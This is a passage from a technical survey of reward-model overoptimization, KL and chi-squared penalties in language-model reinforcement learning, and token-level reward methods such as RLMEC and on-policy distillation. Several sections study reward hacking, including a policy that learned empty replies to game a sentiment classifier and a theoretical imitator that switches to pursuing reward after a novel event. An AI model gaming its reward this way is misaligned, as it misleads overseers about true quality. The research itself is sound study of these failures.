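Seeing this pattern in real models requires a true reward to compare with the measured one, but human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labeled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

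They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is taken to be ln n − (n−1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

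where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The best-of-n formula passed a real test, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. It has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small changes.

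Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so policies could move further before the gold score fell. More preference data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

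They also ran PPO with various KL penalties. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It only made the gold score level off earlier, which they describe as "akin to early stopping". They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If the result holds, the penalty helps only by changing where training settles. This is still useful because developers usually cannot measure the true reward and so do not know when to stop.

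*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, the formula from reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

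KL divergence also turned out to be a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

### Why a small divergence may not be safe

A KL penalty can fail when the reward has extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this for heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Some policies can then have an arbitrarily high measured reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, yet be no more useful than the reference policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure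 stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof moves a small probability $c/t$ onto responses with rewards above $t$. This raises the average reward by at least about $c$, however large $t$ is. If the reference policy earns a reward above $t$ with probability $q(t)$, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{q(t)}$$

With $c = 1$ and the heavy tail $q(t) = t^{-3}$, the divergence is roughly 0.01 nats at $t$ = 1,000 and 0.00003 nats at $t$ = 1,000,000, so the divergence needed for the same gain approaches zero as $t$ grows. With the light tail $q(t) = e^{-t}$, it stays near 1 nat at both values of $t$.

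A policy built this way behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, so the training is wasted, but the policy is dangerous only if its rare high-scoring responses are harmful. Training may also never find such a policy, since the theorem proves only that such policies exist. This problem cannot arise with a checker that gives 0 or 1, because its rewards are bounded.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores on ordinary chatbot text looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting model. They could not search all possible sequences, so the results suggest but do not prove that the rewards are not heavy-tailed.

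The penalty can fail even when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without bound. Yet the gold scores in the 2022 experiments fell, probably because errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses accurately but makes large random errors on average ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to average responses.

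*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem, which remains even if the policy stays close to the reference. A language model's reference policy is usually an imperfect imitation of people, and a policy with a small KL divergence from the imitation can still have a large one from the people. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the imitator takes it with probability 0.005. KL(person‖imitator), the direction that training by prediction minimizes, is only about 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite because the policy sometimes does something that the person never would.

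The gap is largest in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyzed an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about a person's behavior, each written as a program, and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For any such program, there is another that behaves identically until some simple event that has never happened before, then pursues reward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its prior probability is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so past data cannot change this ratio. The imitator therefore assigns a probability of about $2^{-\Delta}$ to a switch to pursuing reward. A trained policy can wait for the event, incur a one-time penalty of about Δ bits (0.69Δ nats), and then pursue reward with almost no further penalty. More data barely helps, because simple events that have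 never happened before remain possible for a very long time.

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a chat, with Mixtral as both the student and the reference policy. The reward was a small classifier's score for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune, because a weak one failed to restrain the policy once it found a high-scoring strategy and a strong one kept it from learning anything. So they built a policy network whose total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit over the 256-token conversation.

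With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few empty replies used much of the policy's budget, but after those Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so the rest used little. A budget of 10 nats led to a partial version of the same behavior. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

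A policy allowed a total divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy can always produce an event that the reference policy would produce once in $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, conversations. Averaged over the 256 tokens, this divergence is below 0.04 nats per token, which looks harmless, so Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total. With the same limit on total divergence, silence was at least as common in longer conversations, because the switch to silence added to the divergence only once. The experiment confirms that a policy can stay close to an imitator and still behave in a way that the imitated people almost never would. It does not confirm the whole theory, since the teacher's silence was simple for reasons unrelated to being optimal.

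### Stronger penalties and better references

One remedy is to update the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance into $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, should add $b\,d \ln k$ to the gold score. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant and that the distances of the stages add up.

Another remedy is to penalize rare responses more heavily. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the probability ratio itself, where the KL divergence averages its logarithm:

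$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

In the example above, raising the good answer from 0.3 to 0.76 gives a χ² divergence of about 1. Raising the overrated response from 0.0001 to 0.88 adds about 7,700, compared with 8 nats of KL divergence. Under a penalty of β times χ², the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows linearly with the reward, instead of exponentially. The overrated response overtakes the good answer only when β falls to about 0.0001, so the range of safe coefficients is far wider. The heavy-tail construction also fails, because the χ² divergence would be about 1,000 at $t$ = 1,000 and would keep growing with $t$.

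Laidlaw and colleagues used this divergence to derive a guarantee. They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ on the reference policy's behavior. Let $U$ and $V$ be the two rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Then $U = rV + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$, where the error $W$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under a new policy, the average of $W$ can be at most the square root of the χ² divergence (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

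$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

Suppose $r$ = 0.8 and training raises the proxy reward by two standard deviations. If the χ² divergence is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least one standard deviation. If the divergence is 16, the bound is −0.5 standard deviations, which does not guarantee any improvement. Developers need $r$ to use the bound but can only estimate $r$, since the true reward is unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues also acknowledge that training may not be able to raise the bound above zero.

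For tasks with many steps, the divergence in this bound compares occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the choice of action in each state, and small differences in those choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one reply, but they can differ once a model uses tools or holds a longer conversation. Occupancy measures are harder to work with, because estimating their divergence requires training an extra network to tell the two policies' behavior apart.

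Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reached a similar conclusion for learning from a fixed set of preferences. They argued that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting to flawed rewards. Their alternative, χ²-Preference Optimization, changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns directly from preference pairs. They proved that it can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

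Neither χ² method solves the problem of the imperfect imitator, because both measure distance from the imitator instead of the person. They penalize rare behavior much more heavily but don't rule it out. Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, a "pessimistic" imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any of several plausible models of the person. If the correct model is among them, no action gets a higher probability than the person would give it, so staying close to this imitator means staying close to the person. The probabilities may sum to less than 1, in which case the system sometimes asks a person for help. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They also accept that keeping a system close to human behavior may limit how far it can surpass people.

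### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 version of *Correlated Proxies* compares these penalties. In the chatbot test, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better.

| Penalty | Chatbot | Glucose control (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) |
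|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL, on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| χ², on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 |
| χ², on states and actions | same as above | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| Reference policy, untrained | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |

Training without a penalty made every policy much worse than its reference policy. For the chatbot, both the KL and χ² penalties prevented this, and the choice between them mattered much less: their results differed by 0.13, while the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of coefficients, which is valuable because developers cannot normally use the true reward to choose the coefficient. In glucose control, the policy improved on its reference only when the penalty applied to states as well as actions.

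These results are compatible with the 2022 finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. Laidlaw and colleagues compared policies at the end of training, while Gao and colleagues compared them at equal distances from the starting model. A penalty can prevent a very bad final policy without improving on the best policy reached during training. There is therefore good evidence that KL penalties reduce reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) compared with long, unconstrained training. Whether they do better than stopping at the right moment is still unsettled.

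Recent work studies other versions of the problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the correlation framework using robust optimization, which generally means preparing for the worst case among several possibilities. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied KL penalties with a checker as the reward and found that the stability of training can depend on how the software estimates the penalty. Some comparisons between penalties may therefore partly reflect differences in implementation.

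Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large the KL budget should be for a given amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that a policy within $K$ nats of the reference policy, guided by $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

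$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget than the data can support wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimization. The useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the model using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward achieved with each proxy closely followed the square root of ln $M$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, ln $M$ without the square root fitted almost as well. These tests support the predicted gains more directly than the recommended budget, because they measured the peak true reward,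 not whether the best KL divergence grew as predicted. The researchers also used best-of-n sampling and the formula for π\* to select or reweight responses from the reference policy, without training any policies, so it remains open whether the rule also holds for reinforcement learning.

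## From 2023: rewards for single tokens and minimum edits

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its starting point, but it does not identify the tokens that need to change. GRPO's advantage does not identify them either, because it is the same for every token in a response.

Suppose a model must compute 3×4+2 and writes "3×4=14, 14+2=16", which is eleven tokens if each number, sign and comma counts as one. A negative advantage pushes down the probability of all eleven, including the opening "3×4=", which could also appear in a correct solution.

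Averaging over many responses partly solves this. Suppose two responses in a group of eight are correct, and all eight begin with "3×4=". Those tokens receive an advantage of 1.73 in the two correct responses and −0.58 in the other six. These add up to about zero, which is right because the opening made no difference to the outcome. But the updates cancel exactly only where the same token follows the same context. Once the responses diverge, most later tokens occur in a single response, and their updates depend on how the rest of that response turned out.

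*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) raised this problem for training on human judgments. A single reward carries little information about a long text, and people find it hard to compare answers that each have several different faults. The paper proposed collecting feedback on which part of a text has which kind of fault.

*Beyond Imitation* (2023) introduced FIGA, which pairs a model's first response to a difficult query with a revised version and trains the model on the contrast between them. FIGA scored 3.2 points above the fine-tuned model it started from and 1.8 points above PPO. It gives different tokens different signals but doesn't use reinforcement learning.

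### RLMEC: rewards from a minimal correction

*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas in a method called RLMEC. The method corrects a wrong solution with as few changes as possible and derives a reward for each token from the correction.

The corrections come from a second model, the rewriter. To train it, Chen and colleagues collected wrong solutions from the model they wanted to improve and split them into steps at each full stop or question mark. They gave each solution to Claude 2, a commercial model from 2023, together with the question and a correct solution. Claude 2 identified the earliest wrong step and rewrote the solution from there. They instructed it to make minimal modifications and gave it some handwritten examples in which very few tokens changed. Chen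 and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of their starting model on these outputs. On question answering, the rewriter made slightly smaller edits than Claude 2 and was about as accurate.

Correcting "3×4=14, 14+2=16" to "3×4=12, 12+2=14" replaces three numbers and keeps the other eight tokens. A fresh solution such as "4+4+4+2=14" would also be correct, but comparing it with the original would not show where the original went wrong.

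The rewriter does not need to write out a correction to produce rewards. The software feeds it the policy's own solution and reads off the probability that the rewriter would have given to each token:

$$R_j = \text{clip}\big(P_{\text{rewriter}}(\hat{s}_j \mid q, s, \hat{s}, \hat{s}_{<j}) - 0.5,\ a,\ b\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s$ the correct solution and $\hat{s}$ the policy's solution. A rewriter that changes as little as possible should copy correct tokens with high probability and wrong ones with low probability. Subtracting 0.5 makes the reward positive for correct tokens and negative for wrong ones.

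The limits $a$ and $b$ depend on whether the whole solution is correct. For a wrong solution they are −0.1 and 0, so correct tokens get no reward and wrong ones get a small penalty. For a correct solution they are 0 and 0.5, so no token gets a penalty. The largest possible reward is therefore five times the largest possible penalty.

The table applies the rule to the example, with invented probabilities.

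| Token | Rewriter's probability | Minus 0.5 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (after "3×4=") | 0.03 | −0.47 | −0.10 |
| 14 (before "+2") | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| 16 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| each of the other eight | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |

The minimum-edit constraint makes these probabilities usable. Without the constraint, the rewriter might give a good word a probability of 0.3 only because it would have phrased the step differently, and the word would receive a penalty.

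Even with the constraint, the rewards are less certain after the first mistake. The rewriter was trained to continue only corrected text, but during scoring, the text before the second "14" contains the uncorrected "3×4=14". Repeating 14 is consistent with that step, and so is 14+2=16, so the rewriter could reasonably give either number a high or a low probability.

RLMEC uses these rewards in place of the advantage in PPO's clipped objective:

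$$\min\big(r_j R_j,\ \text{clip}(r_j,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, R_j\big)$$

where $r_j$ is again the importance ratio, and ε is 0.3 for the 7B model and 0.4 for the 13B model (7 and 13 billion parameters). A fixed copy of the starting model writes the solutions and supplies the denominator of the ratio. Clipping therefore acts on the total change since the start of training, whereas in ordinary PPO it acts on the change since the latest batch. If the starting model gave the first "14" a probability of 0.60, the penalty stops pushing once that probability falls below 0.42 in the 7B model, which would still make the mistake often.

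### The imitation term

A penalty on "14" also leaves open which token should replace it. Lowering one logit raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the likeliest alternative gains most, whether or not it is right. RLMEC therefore adds a second term, which trains the policy to write the corrected solution $\tilde{s}$ when given only the question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} = -\sum_j w_j \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{s}_j \mid q, \tilde{s}_{<j})$$

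The weight $w_j$ is γ for tokens that the rewriter replaced or added, and φγ for tokens it kept, where φ is a factor that reduces the weight of unimportant tokens. To find the changed tokens, the software computes the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. If $D_{i,j}$ is the distance between the first $i$ tokens of the original and the first $j$ tokens of the correction, then

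$$D_{i,j} = \min\big(D_{i-1,j} + 1,\ D_{i,j-1} + 1,\ D_{i-1,j-1} + \mathbb{1}[\hat{s}_i \neq \tilde{s}_j]\big)$$

Filling in a table of these values and tracing back through the smallest ones identifies the edits. In the example, the distance is 3. The three new numbers make up 79% of the total weight with φ = 0.1, compared with 27% if the weights were equal.

This term has no importance ratio and no clipping, so nothing stops it from raising the probability of "12" all the way to 1.

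The minimum-edit constraint applies to the rewriter, and only through an instruction and examples. RLMEC does not count or limit the tokens whose probabilities change in the policy. Because the policy uses the same weights in every context, correcting three numbers also changes its predictions elsewhere. The method also needs a correct solution for every training problem, since the rewriter takes one as input both when it corrects and when it scores.

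### What RLMEC achieved, and which part did the work

Chen and colleagues tested RLMEC on models from 2023: Llama 2 fine-tuned for question answering, and MAmmoTH, a model already trained for mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four question-answering and four mathematics test sets. Rejection sampling here means sampling solutions, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them.

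| Method | Questions, 7B | Mathematics, 7B | Questions, 13B | Mathematics, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.89 | 36.95 | 64.70 | 41.04 |
| PPO, one reward per response | 55.69 | 35.78 | 64.61 | 40.86 |
| DPO | 60.42 | 24.49 | 66.43 | 30.11 |
| Rejection sampling | 60.81 | 36.94 | 65.31 | 41.30 |
| Rejection sampling plus the rewriter's corrections | 60.85 | 38.12 | 66.30 | 42.96 |
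| RLMEC | 62.12 | 38.23 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

RLMEC had the best average in every column. PPO with one reward per response made the models slightly worse, and DPO made them much worse at mathematics, which Chen and colleagues attribute to poor training pairs. FIGA fell below the starting model on question answering, scoring 54.88% with the 7B model, despite its good results in *Beyond Imitation*.

Rejection sampling with corrections uses neither token-level rewards nor reinforcement learning, yet in mathematics it achieved 1.17 of RLMEC's 1.28 points of improvement at 7B and a little over half of RLMEC's improvement at 13B. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning from corrected solutions.

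In an ablation, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method from the 13B version, and the results support the same conclusion. ECQA and ARC test question answering, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the last column gives results for the mathematics part of the general exam MMLU.

| Version | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 |
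| Full RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| No token-level rewards | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Imitation term only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| No imitation term | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

Removing token-level rewards barely changes the scores. GSM8K accuracy rises by 0.23 points, or three problems out of 1,319. The other three scores all fall, but only by 0.6 to 0.7 points, which is less than the sampling error of a single score on these test sets (about 0.9 to 1.6 points). The imitation term alone produces half to two-thirds of the improvement on those three sets and scores higher than the full method on GSM8K.

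Without the imitation term, in contrast, the model scores lower on all four sets than it did before training, and its school mathematics score falls from 56.63% to 7.35%. Chen and colleagues explain that correct behavior is hard to find from token rewards alone because there are so many possible responses. That would explain a lack of progress, but a fall this large means that training with these rewards damaged abilities the model already had, and clipping did not prevent it.

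RLMEC is therefore better evidence for imitating minimal corrections than for token-level reinforcement learning. The source of the corrections may also matter. In another experiment, a 7B policy did better with a 7B rewriter than with a 13B one (38.23% against 37.46% in mathematics), perhaps because corrections from a copy of the same model are closer to what the policy would write itself.

### Updating only the uncertain tokens

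Later methods tried to find the important tokens without a rewriter or a correct solution. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the policy's own uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the next-token distribution, at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to competition problems. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions, meaning one token had roughly 99.9% of the probability. Only a fifth were above 0.672 nats, which is about the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

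The high-entropy positions tended to hold words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "however", "suppose" and "thus". Wang, Yu and colleagues call these forking tokens. The low-entropy positions held word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions. As a check, the researchers changed the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, separately for the two kinds of token. Lowering it at forking tokens hurt the model's accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere.

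Their training method multiplies each token's term in the objective by an indicator:

$$\mathbb{1}\big[H_t \geq \tau\big] \cdot \min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_t\big)$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at position $t$, and the software sets the threshold τ so that 20% of the tokens in each batch pass. Each surviving token still receives the advantage of its whole response. The rest of the recipe is DAPO.

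| Model | Average on six tests, all tokens | Average, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | 25.42 | 26.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | 38.13 | 42.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | 45.63 | 56.67 |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. The exact share of tokens used mattered little between 10% and 50%, but training on every token clearly hurt the two larger models' performance.

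When a sampled token already has 99.9% of the probability, its gradient with respect to the logits is close to zero. Half of the tokens therefore had almost no direct effect on training, which makes it less surprising that most were dispensable. The exceptions are unlikely tokens sampled at positions where another token is almost certain. These have large gradients, and masking them out may be part of why the method helps.

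The largest gains were on AIME, an annual competition with 30 problems, so 11 points amount to about three problems. On MATH500, the 32B model gained only 0.52 points. Larger models gained more, and the 8B model gained almost nothing. Training on forking tokens also made responses longer at every size. Wang, Yu and colleagues saw an improvement on Llama-3.1-8B too, but they consider that evidence less convincing because both versions scored low.

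Masking a token's gradient also does not freeze its probability, because updates to other tokens still change the shared weights. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, so a wrong token can have low entropy. In "3×4=14", the wrong number is part of a mathematical expression, where entropy is usually low. Unless the model was unsure at that point, the method would mask the token that RLMEC was designed to correct.

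### A teacher's probabilities as rewards

On-policy distillation gives every token its own reward by comparing two models. The policy, here called the student, writes a response. A stronger model, the teacher, then reads it and assigns a probability to each token. The reward is the log ratio

$$R_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The average of this reward over the tokens the student might write at that point is −KL(student‖teacher). Suppose that after "3×4=" the student gives "14" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01. The reward for writing "14" is ln(0.01/0.6), or −4.1. If the student gives "12" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.98, the reward for "12" is 1.2. The method is equivalent to a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference policy and no other reward, so it needs neither a checker nor a correct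 solution.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student wrote, including its mistakes. Ordinary distillation trains the student on the teacher's responses, which seldom contain the situations that the student's mistakes lead to. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, compared the two approaches with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the 4B base model as the student. On-policy distillation raised accuracy on MATH500 from 57.65% to 79.05%, while fine-tuning on the teacher's responses lowered it to 55.40%.

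The Qwen3 team reported in 2025 that on-policy distillation matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests with a fraction of the compute, and Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* replicated this. Shao and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 as model families that use the method, either to train small models or to merge several specialized models into one.

The rewards turn out to concentrate the updates on few tokens, although nothing in the method requires it. Shao and colleagues minimized half the squared log ratio at each token, and found that the size of the resulting gradient with respect to the logits (the sum of its absolute values) is

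$$2\,\Big|\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\Big|\,\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_t)\big)$$

This is 3.3 for the "14" above and about 0.0002 for an "=" to which the student gives a probability of 0.99 and the teacher 0.999. In the distilled model's responses, the 10% of tokens with the largest gap between teacher and student accounted for 74.6% of the total. The 10% with the highest entropy accounted for 42.4%, so uncertainty was a much weaker guide to which tokens this method changes.

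Shao and colleagues then increased the weight of tokens to which the student had assigned a low probability. This raised the 1.7B student's average accuracy on AMC, another mathematics competition, from 39.38% to 43.12%, but lowered the 4B student's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 17.08% to 14.17%.

A teacher model can help a student surprisingly little, even if it scores higher on benchmarks. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success. The teacher and student must have compatible patterns of reasoning, and the teacher must have abilities that the student did not encounter in its own training.

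Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* that a 1.5B student learned a lot from a related 1.5B teacher that had been improved by reinforcement learning, but little from a 7B teacher with higher benchmark scores. The smaller teacher's strongest corrections fell mostly on sentence openings and on words that steer the reasoning, while the larger teacher's fell more on digits and technical content. Large corrections can produce little learning because how far the student moves also depends on how readily its weights can express the corrections and on whether corrections at different positions reinforce or cancel one another.

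The opposite failure is that the student's text becomes incoherent. An update that brings the student closer to the teacher at the sampled positions also changes its predictions elsewhere, and may lead it to produce text that it cannot continue sensibly. The next batch then consists of such text, on which the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide. Hong and colleagues found that some students first need training on the teacher's own responses. This training barely improved accuracy by itself, but with enough of it, later on-policy distillation brought substantial gains on AIME.

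The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses includes the effect of each token on all later ones, so its gradient weights token $t$ by the sum of the rewards from $t$ onward. Most software uses only the token's own reward, $R_t$. This avoids adding up the noise of thousands of later terms in a long response, but it ignores how the token affects later ones. Fu, Huang and colleagues studied what this substitution changes, and *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of their work, describes the token-level version as "surprisingly brittle" on long tasks.

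Matching the teacher in training also does not guarantee matching it elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. The student reached 99.34% of the teacher's average score on tests similar to its training data. On harder competitions it scored 3.73% below its own starting point, even though the teacher generally outperformed the student there. When the teachers were copies of the student specialized by reinforcement learning, the student's scores on the harder tests still fell, but by less than the teachers' had. A stronger teacher combined with broader training data eliminated this drop.

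### The same model as teacher

Self-distillation removes the need for a stronger model. The teacher is the student itself with extra information in its context, usually the correct solution $s$:

$$R_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, s, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The method relies on evaluation being easier than generation. A model that would write "3×4=14" unaided may give "14" a low probability once the solution is in its context. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) puts the memory saving at 40% to 60% compared with using a separate teacher.

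RLMEC's rewriter resembles the teacher in self-distillation, since both begin as copies of the policy and have the correct solution in their input. The main difference is that self-distillation has no minimum-edit constraint, so its teacher may give a token a low probability because the solution words the same idea differently. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* notes that some tokens with a high KL divergence may reflect only style.

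Another risk is that the teacher is confident because it has seen the answer, which the student has not. A model that can see the answer does not need to write "wait" or check a step, so the student may learn to stop doing so. Cui and colleagues cite work in which self-distillation suppressed expressions of uncertainty, improving results on the training domain but worsening them outside it. Some researchers now use an ordinary checker to decide whether a response's tokens should become more or less likely, and use the self-teacher only to decide by how much. Another method, AntiSD, reverses the self-teacher's signal for mathematics, pushing the student away from the self-teacher.

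The same effect can be useful when the aim is shorter reasoning. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models, used self-distillation with no task reward on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The student adopted its teacher's shorter reasoning without losing performance.

### Charging a token for later departures

The KL penalty can itself distinguish between tokens. GRPO normally adds it to the loss one token at a time, so each token pays only for its own departure from the reference policy. But an early token also determines the contexts that follow, and the policy may depart much further from the reference policy in some of these than in others. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, showed that the gradient of the full objective includes this effect and that the usual loss leaves it out. This is the same omission as in token-level distillation. Their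 method, FRPO, restores the missing term by changing the advantage of token $t$ in response $i$ to

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i - \beta \sum_{j \geq t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,j} \mid x, y_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,j} \mid x, y_{i,<j})}$$

Take a correct response of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of 1.73 and an average log ratio of 0.028 per token. With β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the first token's advantage falls by 0.28 to 1.45, the middle token's falls by 0.14, and the last one's hardly changes. The software already has the log ratios, so the correction costs only a running sum. (Software can estimate a KL penalty in several ways, which differ in their gradients.)

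It may seem simpler to subtract the whole penalty from each response's reward before GRPO compares the group. Yao and colleagues explain why this goes wrong. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, dividing by the standard deviation makes the expected gradient

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\big)$$

GRPO therefore weights a prompt by 2 if the model solves it half the time and by about 10 if it solves it 1% of the time. A penalty inside the reward is divided the same way, so its strength varies from prompt to prompt, and all tokens in a response again share one total. Training with the penalty inside the reward collapsed at all three model sizes. FRPO applies its correction after the division.

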